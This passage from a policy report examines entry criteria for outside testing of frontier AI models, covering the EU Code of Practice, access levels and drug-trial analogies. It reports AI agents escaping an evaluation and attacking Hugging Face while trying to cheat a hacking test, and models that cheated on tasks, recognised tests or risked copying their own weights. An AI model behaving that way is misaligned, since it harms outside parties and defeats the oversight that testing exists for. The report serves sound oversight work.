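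Dropping the readiness gate does not help much if the developer chooses what outsiders may observe, because it can still keep them away from the place where something goes wrong. METR's first assessment at OpenAI concerns a single training run. The July attack began in an evaluation on a separate system, where a team assigned to training might have had no reason to look. At a minimum, outside observers need a complete list of the systems on which the company runs its most capable models, so they know what their assignment excludes.

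Observers may also be too slow. The attack on Hugging Face lasted six days, so a team that reviewed logs every two weeks could easily have learned of it only afterwards, and a quarterly report would have come even later. Only live monitoring with someone ready to intervene could have stopped the agents in time, and providing it is the developer's job. Outsiders can check that such monitoring exists and try to defeat it, as METR did at Anthropic, but their presence does not justify relaxing the containment condition.

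The compromise fails most clearly when a dangerous model is already in use inside the company. Observers can see what the model has done, but they may learn little about what else it could do unless someone actively tests it. Under this scheme, outsiders can't run those tests until after the gate. Meanwhile, the gate doesn't stop the developer from running dangerous tests of its own, as OpenAI did in July, or from giving the model to more and more employees.

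A deadline would reduce this problem. Outside testing could wait for better documents or a more stable checkpoint, but only until the model was in widespread internal use, the point by which METR wanted developers to have done their own tests. After that, testers would start with whatever documents and checkpoint were available, provided the environment was contained, and describe the gaps in their report. Someone other than the developer should decide when use has become widespread, because otherwise the developer could postpone the deadline too.

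## What the EU Code and other written rules require

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has rules on which outsiders should test frontier AI models and what the developer must give them. Other texts cover some of the same topics, including a standard from the evaluators' own forum, advice from UK AISI and a law in Illinois. Most of them deal more with access than with preparation.

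### Legal status of the Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Companies can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they do this. As of August 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta was not on the list. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and prove its compliance another way. Signing makes compliance easier to prove, but even following the Code is not conclusive evidence of it.

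According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission can enforce these parts of the Act from August 2, 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance. This later deadline applies to Claude Opus 4 and o3, but not to Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. On this timetable, the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months as of December 2026, so there has been little time to find out how strictly it will read the Code's vaguer terms.

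The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter doubted that the Commission had enough staff to supervise these developers. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they urged it to expand the safety unit of its AI Office, which is responsible for that supervision, to 100 people. They had written the rules for about 5 to 15 companies. But the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and by some estimates there will be hundreds of such models within a few years.

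### When outsiders must test a model

Before putting a model on the EU market, a developer must carry out a full risk assessment. The developer identifies the risks, works out scenarios in which they could cause harm, tests the model, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. Every assessment must cover four risks: loss of control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Both the developer's own staff and independent external evaluators must do some of the testing.

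Earlier in development, the developer only has to run lighter tests, which can be automated and don't have to involve outsiders. It chooses in advance when to run them, for example after a certain amount of training or when more people get access to the model. If the results are worrying, it should test more broadly or deeply, or start the full assessment.

The Code may never require outside testing of a model that a company keeps for its own use, unless a light test or an incident leads the company to begin a full assessment early. The main model in the attack on Hugging Face was one that its company kept for its own use. METR's complaint that testing before release comes too late also applies to this part of the Code.

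The Code has two exceptions to the rule on outside testing. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed, or than one that was on the market before the Code appeared. To use this exception, the developer must meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- It does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
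- The new model scores no higher than the old one on lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error.
- It knows of no difference between the models, for example in their safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

This is a sensible way to save testers' time on small updates, but it depends on light tests, which can miss a dangerous ability. It could also let risk build up gradually, because the developer may disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk, and a model that qualifies can later serve as the reference for the next one. If each of ten updates adds one point to a benchmark score, the last model scores ten points above the one that outsiders tested, although no single step looked important. The developer is supposed to leave a safety margin for uncertainty, but the Code does not limit the number of steps.

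Under the second exception, a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator may release the model without any outside test. It must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and it must account for the missing evidence when it judges the risk. Evaluators are scarce enough that this exception could apply often. By contrast, an American drug sponsor that cannot get an ethics board's approval may not start its trial.

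### Duties of developers and evaluators

Appendix 3 of the Code contains the main conditions for an outside test. This table divides them between the two sides:

| | Developer | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | Choose qualified evaluators and explain the choice to the AI Office | Have expertise in the risk, and skill and experience in testing models |
| Security | Protect the model when granting deep access, and check the background of people who could reach unreleased weights | Have suitable information security and agree to protect any trade secrets it needs to see |
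| Access | Give adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the model's internal workings, its written reasoning and a helpful-only version | |
| Information | Supply the model's specification and system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate | |
| Time | Allow enough to design or adapt the tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results | |
| Resources | Provide computing for long runs and reruns, and engineers to help find bugs | Have enough staff (the developer may take its word for this) |
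| Test records | Do not store or analyse the evaluator's inputs and outputs without permission | Decide whether to give permission |

The Code binds only the companies that sign it. The evaluator's column lists what the developer must look for in an evaluator, so an evaluator with poor security would not itself breach the Code.

The Code gives examples of suitable qualifications, such as a doctorate, having developed a widely used test of the risk in question, or three years' relevant work. The evaluator must also have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. The developer can presumably pay the evaluator a fee, but a small firm that earns most of its income from one AI company would struggle to meet this requirement.

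Two of the conditions address problems that testers had already faced. One requires engineers to help find software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. The other, on test records, would help with a problem METR had in November 2025, when it could read a model's reasoning only through a connection that let OpenAI keep copies.

The Code is less clear about how much access a developer must give. Its glossary does not define "adequate", the central word in the appendix. It does define "including" as introducing a minimum, which would make access to a model's internal workings compulsory. But the appendix sentence that uses "including" also says "as appropriate", and the glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. A developer and an evaluator could therefore disagree in good faith about whether a helpful-only version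 is enough.

The Code gives at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example of appropriate testing time for most risks and methods. A shorter test is therefore not automatically a breach, but a developer that allowed three days would need a good explanation. A company that has not yet found an evaluator should start early, because a public call of 20 business days followed by a test of the same length takes eight weeks, not counting time for contracts or repairs.

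### After the test

Developers must send the AI Office a "Model Report" by the time they put the model on the market. In it, they must describe the access and resources that outside evaluators received, include any available reports from those evaluators, and explain whether the findings influenced the decision to release. If no outsider tested the model, the developer must show which exception applied. Evaluators can also tell the AI Office directly what access they had, which would make it harder for a developer to overstate that access.

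The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release, and there is no waiting period like the FDA's 30 days. The Office can also agree to receive the full report up to 15 business days late. It then gets an interim version that gives the developer's reasons for going ahead but can omit the details of the outside testing. The Office might therefore learn three weeks after release that the evaluators had received the wrong checkpoint.

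After a model's release, the Code also requires its developer to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, along with the written reasoning of both where available. Models that qualify as similarly safe are exempt from this requirement too.

A developer may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test a released model, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not deliberately misusing confidential user data. It also may not normally delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. Appendix 3 has no equivalent protections for evaluators who test a model before its release, when a critical report would be most inconvenient for the developer, so these evaluators depend more on the contract they negotiate.

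### The proposed access levels

Charnock and colleagues tried to make the Code's idea of appropriate access more concrete. The glossary mentions three ways of doing something appropriately: through best practice, through the state of the art, or through more innovative methods. In their paper of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues match an access level to each. In condensed form:

| | AL1 (best practice) | AL2 (state of the art) adds | AL3 (more innovative) adds |
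|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Questions and answers with checkpoints and a helpful-only version, written reasoning, filters that testers can switch off | Further training on the testers' own data, and the probability of each word the model produces | Full access to the model's internal calculations and its filters |
| Information | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Deployment settings and a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
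| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or a release that depends on the test |

Deeper access can sometimes make up for a lack of time. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. Testers who can only ask questions need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If they can see the probability of each word, as at AL2, they can calculate the chance of that exact answer from a single query. This works for a fixed piece of text but helps much less with a long task in which the model uses tools and could go wrong in thousands of ways.

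AL1 starts from what appears to be accepted practice, letting outsiders question a model before release. The Code explicitly gives outsiders a version with few safeguards after release. Charnock and colleagues argue that providing it before release would pose similar risks and costs, so AL1 includes this earlier access. They point out that companies have occasionally allowed fine-tuning or shown outsiders how their filters work, and they think every frontier developer could provide AL2 today. At the time of their paper, no outside evaluator had tried AL3's full access on a model with private weights.

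The time row is the weakest part of the scheme. Charnock and colleagues treat 20 business days as a requirement, but the Code gives it only as an example. They also say testers at AL1 lack the time to design new tests or repeat old ones, yet AL1 includes at least 20 business days, which they argue elsewhere is enough for both. They describe AL2 as offering longer access, but its minimum is also 20 business days.

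AL3 is the only level that requires more than 20 business days, because its methods are experimental and the testers have more material to study. It doesn't specify how many more. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days, and most testing times that companies have disclosed are much shorter.

The suggestion to use AL1 for minor updates overlaps with the Code's first exception. If an update scores no higher than its predecessor and meets the other two conditions, the developer does not need an outside evaluator. The models that must be tested externally are mostly those with new abilities, so companies may need AL2 more often than its name suggests.

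The levels are a useful shared vocabulary, since an evaluator who is offered AL2 will know roughly what to expect. But they describe what testers receive, not whether it works. For example, a company could offer AL3 access to a checkpoint with a missing training dataset.

### Other standards and laws

Four other texts differ on whether anything must be true before testing starts.

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, comes fairly close to a list of entry conditions. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, AEF-1 recommends that evaluators receive the system prompt, information about training, earlier internal results and knowledge of the system's vulnerabilities, where these matter for a trustworthy test. It also recommends that evaluators be able to train the model further if users will be able to. The item on vulnerabilities is important because the Code's own list of information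 does not mention known faults. But AEF-1 is not law, and its conditions mostly concern what the evaluator receives.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* involves the most preparation of the four. It recommends five steps to developers, two of which come before anyone gathers evidence. First, the developer states what its safeguards must achieve. For example, if its usage policy forbids using the model for cyberattacks, the requirement is that the safeguards must prevent such use. The developer should also state which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them. Second, it lists its planned safeguards, which can stop people from getting harmful answers, keep dangerous users out altogether or keep the other protections working.

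The developer collects evidence, for example from red teams, only after this. Third parties should either gather some of the evidence or review what the developer has gathered. The developer then plans regular reassessments, because attackers find new methods, and finally decides whether the whole case is convincing.

With a clear requirement, testers know what would count as a failure. Suppose the developer states that its safeguards must stop a novice who has one account and one week. If an expert team needs a month and 50 accounts to get past them, it has learned something useful but has not shown that the safeguards failed their purpose. Without the written requirement, the developer could decide after seeing the result which attackers it had meant to stop. Drug regulators require detailed protocols before phase 2 partly to prevent such reinterpretation. UK AISI's steps are voluntary,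 however, and cover only safeguards against misuse. They would not have helped Apollo prepare for its deception tests on Claude Opus 4.

Illinois SB 315, the state's law on compliance audits, does not set an entry condition for red teaming or require companies to adopt one. If a company includes such a condition in its safety policy, the law could enforce it indirectly, because an auditor might check whether the company kept the policy's promises.

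The report on secure access by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, covers preparation, but its conditions are mainly about giving people access safely. A test could meet all of them and still be a waste of time because the model kept crashing.

Security terms need to be settled early, since arguments over laptops and passwords can use up a short testing window. In their paper on embedded evaluators, Charnock and colleagues suggest that an access agreement should cover access rights, security, the evaluator's independence and legal protection. The security terms could include company-managed devices, limits on each session, staff vetting and rules on copying or keeping notes. Charnock and colleagues caution that a developer with too much control over evaluators' notes could undermine the evaluators' independence. It may also be difficult to predict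 every kind of access evaluators will need, so an agreement that fixes everything beforehand could stop them from following up unexpected findings.

### The United States and the request about UK testers

US federal policy on testing is based on Executive Order 14409 and a voluntary testing framework. The government finalised the framework in August 2026 but did not publish it at the time, so outsiders could not check whether it contained any conditions for starting a test. Any unpublished conditions could still help the companies and agencies that know them, but independent evaluators could not prepare to meet them, and the public could not tell when a developer had ignored them.

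The US government also asked developers to hold models back from UK testers, and later reversed the request. The request worked as an entry gate because it affected whether a round of testing could start, but it was based on politics rather than readiness. It depended on which country the testers worked for, so a developer could not have removed this barrier by finishing its documents or repairing a test connection, as it could with a readiness criterion.

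A government may have legitimate security reasons to worry about sending unreleased models abroad. It could address them by setting a condition that a foreign institute might be able to meet, such as testing on the developer's premises or vetting the staff involved. A plain request to withhold models gives the institute no way to qualify for access. The reversal shows another weakness of such requests, which is that access can be withdrawn or restored without any change in the model, the documents or the testers.

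Ticong's account does not support the idea that the request explains Anthropic's decision to keep Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before release.

The EU Code would not have prevented an episode like this. It requires a qualified evaluator but lets the developer choose one, so a developer could replace UK AISI with another group and justify the change by citing that group's qualifications. Because the field has few skilled teams, replacing one of the most experienced could make the test much worse without breaking any rule.

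### How much preparation the rules demand

The Code requires some preparation, mostly analysis by the developer. Before testing, the developer must work out how the model could cause serious harm. The tests must then use methods at least as good as those of the attackers in these scenarios, and give the model tools like those it will have in real use. This should stop developers from handing outsiders a model and asking them to find problems without specifying what to look for.

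The requirements for the model itself are looser. External evaluators should receive past test results where appropriate, which implies that the developer has run some tests. But the parts of the risk assessment may overlap, and no rule requires the developer to finish its internal work before external testing starts. Appendix 3 does not require the developer to give evaluators the release candidate. The Model Report must describe the limits of the safeguards, but it goes to the AI Office. The developer has no explicit duty to tell evaluators about known failure classes before they begin.

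In the Code, containment is mainly a way to protect the developer's property. Companies must isolate unreleased models, for example in virtual machines, to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights and escapes. Effective isolation would also protect outsiders such as Hugging Face, but a company that checked only whether its weights were secure could miss the danger to those outsiders.

An evaluator could argue that the general rules fill these gaps. The Code requires tests to be accurate and free from methodological flaws, and it is meant to be interpreted according to its purpose. On this view, a checkpoint with a serious fault does not give "adequate" access, however many days the testers have with it. The argument is reasonable, but it would mostly be useful afterwards, in a dispute about whether the assessment was good enough.

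If the Code had applied to the release of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic would have had to tell the AI Office what access Apollo received and how Apollo's advice affected the decision to release it. Anthropic might also have had to give Apollo more time and information. But no provision would clearly have required Anthropic to look for the missing dataset before giving Apollo the snapshot, or to have Apollo repeat its tests after the repair.

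The written rules therefore mainly guarantee access, and require preparation only in places. The EU was probably right to put access first, because outsiders without it cannot test anything, however well prepared the model is. The drawback is that nobody is responsible for checking readiness at the start. The FDA can put a trial on hold if the sponsor's brochure is misleading or incomplete, but evaluators who receive equally poor documents can only complain, do their best or withdraw. If they withdraw late, the developer may not have time to find anyone else.

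## What the cases imply for a set of entry criteria

There is no written rule to copy, so entry criteria have to draw on what happened when nobody checked readiness. The table compares the drug trials and AI tests, and its last column is a judgement made with hindsight.

| Case | Missing condition | Who knew | Effect on the test | Would an entry gate have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGN1412 (2006) | Evidence of how strongly human T cells would react, and a wait between volunteers | Nobody saw the danger, though relevant data had been public since 2003 | All six men who received the drug became critically ill | Yes, by requiring a lower first dose and a longer wait |
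| BIA 10-2474 (2016) | A rule for when to stop dosing a group | Biotrial knew a man was in hospital, but not how ill he was | The rest of his group took another dose | Partly. A reviewer could have spotted the gap, but stopping a day earlier might not have spared anyone |
| Phase 3 cancer trials without phase 2 evidence | Evidence that the drug works | The sponsors | Large trials of drugs that failed | Unknown, because the analysis left out successful trials |
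| GPT-4o (2024) | Slack in a one-week schedule for tests of catastrophic risk | OpenAI | The team finished, with little time for surprises | A little. The fallback model was probably worth more |
| o3 (2025) | Time for some testers, and proof that early checkpoints matched the final model | OpenAI | Readers had to trust OpenAI that METR's results still applied | Yes, by requiring a list of changes between versions |
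| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | One finetuning dataset | Unclear when Anthropic found out | Excessive obedience coloured most of Apollo's results | Partly. An inventory would have exposed the gap, which was not the only cause |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Proof of OpenAI's written answers | OpenAI and METR | METR relied on answers it could only partly check | The checklist was already a partial gate |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | More than a few days, and tests the model would not recognise | Anthropic and the testers | Apollo could not tell how far test recognition explained the good behaviour | For the time, yes. For the recognition, no |
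| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2025) | A stable final checkpoint | OpenAI, by November 12 | METR had about two days of usable testing before its preliminary report | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Tasks that resist cheating | OpenAI knew the model sometimes cheated, but not how often it would on METR's tasks | Estimates of the time horizon ran from 11 to more than 270 hours | Yes, with a small trial run |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Reliable access to summaries of the model's reasoning, and time | Unclear | UK AISI did not finish its agentic tests | Probably, by testing the connection first |
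| Hugging Face break-in (2026) | Containment and live monitoring | Some OpenAI staff knew that models had escaped before | Agents attacked an outside company | Yes, if it had covered internal tests |

Most of the items missing in the AI cases were small. A developer can supply an inventory of datasets, a list of changes between versions or a working connection without improving the model. A short trial on a few tasks would have exposed several of the other problems.

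The cases are a biased sample because journalists and evaluators write mostly about tests that ran into trouble. They suggest which checks are worth making, but they don't show how often requiring those checks before a test would prevent problems or cause unnecessary delay.

### From drug prerequisites to AI criteria

Animal and laboratory studies correspond to a developer's internal evaluations. Both are cheaper and less realistic than the test that follows, and help decide how that test should begin. A drug sponsor has to hand over full tables of data and name the people who evaluated them, and a developer could do the same with its test transcripts. Sponsors must also dose animals for about as long as they will dose people, at least in shorter trials. Similarly, if outside testers plan to let agents work for 24 hours straight, the developer should already have run some agents for that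 long, in case a fault appears only late in a task.

For an AI model, the counterpart of manufacturing data is a fixed and identified checkpoint. A developer can identify a checkpoint with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. Publishing the hashes of the tested and released versions would show whether the two versions were the same. Testers who reach the model only through the developer's servers cannot compute the hash themselves, so someone with inside access would have to confirm it. The record should also list the training datasets.

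The investigator's brochure corresponds to the documentation that testers receive. Bial had a brochure, but it was misleading, so the criterion should be whether testers can use the document. They could read it before their testing time begins, ask questions, and try to reproduce one known fault from its description.

The stopping rules that protect volunteers in a drug trial correspond to escalation rules in an AI test, which set out when to pause the test and whom to warn. An AI test also needs rules for findings that are dangerous in themselves, such as a working method for attacking a hospital's computers.

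Returning the model is the testers' equivalent of a clinical hold. Testers who found a condition unmet would stop, explain the problem in writing and wait for an answer. As with a hold, testing would resume only after they accepted the developer's answer. The wait should not count against their remaining days. Unlike the FDA, however, the testers cannot stop the developer from using or releasing the model.

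In the EU and the UK, a company can make minor changes to a licensed drug by notifying the regulator, but it needs approval for any that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) suggests a similar process for AI models, if regulators ever have to approve them. Entry criteria for red-team access could include the same distinction now. A developer that corrected a typo in the system prompt would only have to tell the testers, while one that finetuned the model again would have to repeat the trial run.

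### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists the conditions that make drug approval workable. Regulators can identify the product and the firm, can see that a test took place, and know roughly what might go wrong. Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly, although the paper leaves open whether that could change.

A finding that a model is ready for testing should apply to one checkpoint and expire when the developer makes a major change. A drug's molecule stays the same through years of trials, so results from thousands of patients can be combined. Fine-tuning a model or changing the software around it can alter its risks, which makes it hard to say when a model counts as new or to combine results from different versions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes developers updating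 their models' weights almost weekly.

Tests of AI are also less validated than tests of drugs. Doctors have measured liver damage from drugs for decades and know what it leads to. Red teams tend to look for harms that someone has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests of financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Progress in AI also makes testing harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

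Statistical proof of the kind drug companies provide would be extremely expensive. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, uses the "rule of three": if *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/*n*. Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 well-funded teams could get a dangerous ability out of a model would require about 3,000 teams to try and fail. At $1 million per team, that would cost $3 billion, about 100 times the essay's estimate for a large drug trial. Entry criteria cannot reasonably require this from internal tests, but they can require a full account of what the developer tried.

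Unlike a rat in a toxicology study, a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Entry criteria should therefore cover how often the model recognised the developer's tests.

Drug trials are designed to protect the people who take the drug. The physician's essay points out that they are not designed to show how someone might use a product against others, which is a central worry with AI. The mapping therefore offers little help with containment and misuse, and criteria for these have to come from fields such as computer security.

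The largest difference is that no independent regulator controls entry. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that access depends on the developer's discretion. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that the public should not rely on such work as formal oversight. Carpenter and Ezell contrast the lack of oversight in AI with American banking, where government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022.

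### The debate over an FDA for AI

The researcher Gary Marcus proposed an FDA-like system for AI to Congress in 2023. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, made a similar call in October 2026. Both proposals concern the release gate, but entry criteria raise the same question of who should be able to refuse, and on what evidence.

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a regulator's power to veto what comes next. The veto improves the testing because companies test more than they otherwise would and follow the regulator's methods more closely. They also have a reason to maintain a good relationship with the regulator, since they will need approval for their next product.

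A voluntary entry gate has little of this force. If an evaluator turns away a badly prepared model, it loses the chance to test the model, and the developer may lose nothing. The gate will therefore have the most effect when the developer needs a result from an outside evaluator, for example to comply with the EU Code.

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed approval scheme modelled on how American regulators certify aircraft. A developer planning a very large training run would need permission first, and would have to estimate how the model's abilities will progress. During training, the regulator would set the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model meets each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. Agreeing on the experiments beforehand makes it harder to reinterpret a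 bad result, and entry criteria could include this step without licensing. But *Certified Safe* concedes that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments for testing them. A developer might also use an unapproved model internally.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a more gradual path. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs. Later they would have to submit risk assessments, and eventually they might need approval before training.

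In the United States, the idea came close to official policy in spring 2026. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that other officials wanted the government to see models first but not to block them.

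The executive order that President Trump signed in June was closer to the second view. Developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to models that have advanced cyber abilities, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing, as law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains. In July, outgoing White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan repeated that the administration would not require formal licences, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

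Just Security's article argues that a voluntary system cannot bind the developers who most need it, such as a reckless company or one that changes its mind. It acknowledges that drugs are a poor analogy for AI as a whole, but argues that a binding test would work for cybersecurity, where the result is relatively objective because the model either exploits a flaw or does not.

Objective scoring is a good reason to start with cyber tests, but the cases show that even an objective score can mislead. Sol raised its results on software tasks by cheating, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a hacking test. A test used for a binding threshold would need the same trial runs and checks for shortcuts as any other test.

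*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) argues against government vetting from a libertarian position. Londoño expects an AI regulator to be open to political pressure and to capture by the companies it oversees. But he thinks the current informal arrangement, which he calls a "licensing system in disguise", could be worse. After Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models in 2026, the government imposed export controls so complex that the company shut the models down. The public never learned what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Londoño writes that a system created by Congress would require officials to publish their reasons and allow appeals.

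This criticism applies equally to entry criteria. If the criteria are secret, whoever controls access can use them to reward friends or keep critics out. The criteria should therefore be public, and anyone who refuses to start a test should give reasons that the other side can answer.

A regulator need not be a government agency. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* described growing interest in a body like FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Such a body could settle disputes over readiness, which neither developers nor evaluators can do impartially.

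Drug approval took decades to develop. A 1906 US law let the government remove drugs from the market but not review them first. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, according to *Certified Safe*, and the next year Congress required evidence of safety before sale. In 1962 it also required proof of effectiveness. Carpenter and Ezell think lighter AI rules could similarly teach regulators what works, but they add that this approach is risky if the first severe accident is hard to recover from.

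### Criteria for three stages of testing

The criteria in this table are an original synthesis of the cases, the drug rules and the guidance for evaluators, and nobody has tried them as a set.

| | Early exploration | Targeted testing | Release-candidate testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this checkpoint have surprising abilities or faults? | How serious is one particular risk? | Do earlier findings hold for the version people will use? |
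| Evidence needed before the start | A contained environment with live monitoring, escalation rules, an identified checkpoint and a rough list of known faults | The same, plus full results of internal tests on that risk, a fault list with prompts and rates, and a successful trial run | The same, plus the final safeguards, a list of changes since the last outside test, before-and-after results for each repair, and time to fix and retest |
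| Who decides | The evaluator | The evaluator, after hearing the developer | The evaluator, once a senior employee with no responsibility for the launch date has confirmed the version |
| Who may waive a condition | The evaluator, except for containment | The evaluator, except for containment, with reasons in the report | The evaluator, except for containment and the identity of the version, with reasons published by the release date |
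| What follows a failure | Test what works and record the rest | Return the model with written reasons and pause the testing period, but start anyway once internal use is widespread | Postpone the launch, or release the model and tell the public that outside testing is incomplete |

Only those who bear the consequences of a missing condition can waive it. A poor fault list mainly wastes the evaluator's time, so the evaluator can decide to go ahead. Nobody can waive containment, because it protects outsiders. If containment fails, the developer should stop its own dangerous tests too.

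Early exploration has few conditions because its purpose is to find problems while the developer can still change the model. Even without access to the model, outsiders can help at this stage by reviewing the developer's test methods. The Frontier Model Forum notes that such reviews are most valuable early, when the developer can still improve the tests.

Targeted testing needs the most preparation, but a narrow question keeps the list of entry criteria short. In its test of Claude Opus 5.5, METR asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR used five tasks over ten business days and did not try to assess whether the model was aligned. Entry criteria for that test would have included internal results on research tasks, a trial of the five tasks and the rate of cheating on similar ones,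 but not documents about biological weapons, which would have been irrelevant.

Evaluators have conditions to meet as well. The Forum wants outside assessors to show that they can handle sensitive access before they get it. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guidance from the international network of government AI institutes, advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they build or run a test, to check that the best models do not already score too high for the test to tell them apart, and to compare automatic grading with human judgement on a sample. An evaluator that skipped these steps could waste its time even if the model were perfectly prepared.

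Release-candidate testing has the strictest rule on identity, because its only purpose is to learn about the version that people will use. The testing can be short if earlier stages went well.

### Whether to wait for a repair

An illustrative calculation helps with the choice between testing a faulty model now and waiting for the developer to fix it. Suppose a tester has 100 hours. A known fault produces 30 findings, and the tester spends 2 hours on each:

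100 − (30 × 2) = 40 hours left

Suppose also that a rare and more serious failure appears once per 50 hours of useful testing on average. The chance of seeing it at least once is:

With 40 hours: 1 − e^(−40/50) ≈ 55%

With all 100 hours: 1 − e^(−100/50) ≈ 86%

If the launch date is fixed, the tester loses time while waiting for the repair. A wait of 30 tester hours leaves 70 hours and a 75% chance of finding the rare failure. A wait of 80 leaves 20 hours and a 33% chance. The fault would have taken up 60 tester hours, so waiting is worthwhile only if it takes fewer than 60.

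Describing the fault to the tester may be better than either option. If good examples let the tester recognise each of the 30 findings in 15 minutes, the findings take 7.5 hours in total, which leaves 92.5 hours and an 84% chance. Waiting for a repair would then make sense only if it took up less than 7.5 hours of testing time.

A description helps much less if the fault also ruins the runs in which it appears. Suppose half of those 92.5 hours produce nothing usable. The tester then has about 46 useful hours and a 60% chance, so it would be worth waiting up to about 54 hours for a repair. An entry gate should therefore depend on how many runs a fault spoils, as well as on whether the developer knows about it.

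These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The rare failure is equally likely to appear in any useful hour, and the tester recognises it.
- The fault produces 30 findings however the tester works, and the time spent on them reveals nothing else.
- The repair works, and it neither hides the rare failure nor creates new faults.
- The tester cannot do other useful work while waiting.

Real testers would probably become quicker after the first few findings, which makes waiting less attractive. The risk that the repair fails does too. With a 30% chance that the fault remains after the wait, the break-even point in the original example falls from 60 hours to about 34. A longer delay may be reasonable if the launch date can move and the tester can work on another model in the meantime, because the wait then takes up calendar days but few tester hours.

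### How developers and evaluators could game the criteria

A developer could use entry criteria to delay scrutiny. It could also fill its list of known faults with 200 vague entries, such as "may sometimes be deceptive", and dismiss almost any finding as already known. A fault should therefore count as known only if the developer has listed it with an example prompt and an approximate rate. If the developer says a fault appears in 1% of runs and testers see it in 20%, the testers have found something new.

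Evaluators can use a few spare tasks for the trial run so that the developer can't train the model on the main ones. This makes the trial a weaker guide to the main test, but it can still reveal a broken connection or a model's tendency to cheat.

Evaluators that depend on a developer's goodwill may also be tempted to waive too many conditions so that the developer invites them back. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes charitable funding for outside assessments as unpredictable and too small, and proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. This would make an evaluator less dependent on any one developer. But the article proposes that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund, and the Forum's members are the developers, so someone independent of them would have to decide who gets the money.

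Any checklist also favours what is easy to check. The international guidance warns that evaluators who automate their tests may come to measure whatever a machine can score. Having testers reproduce a fault from its description takes longer than ticking a box but is much harder to fake.

### Selective internal results

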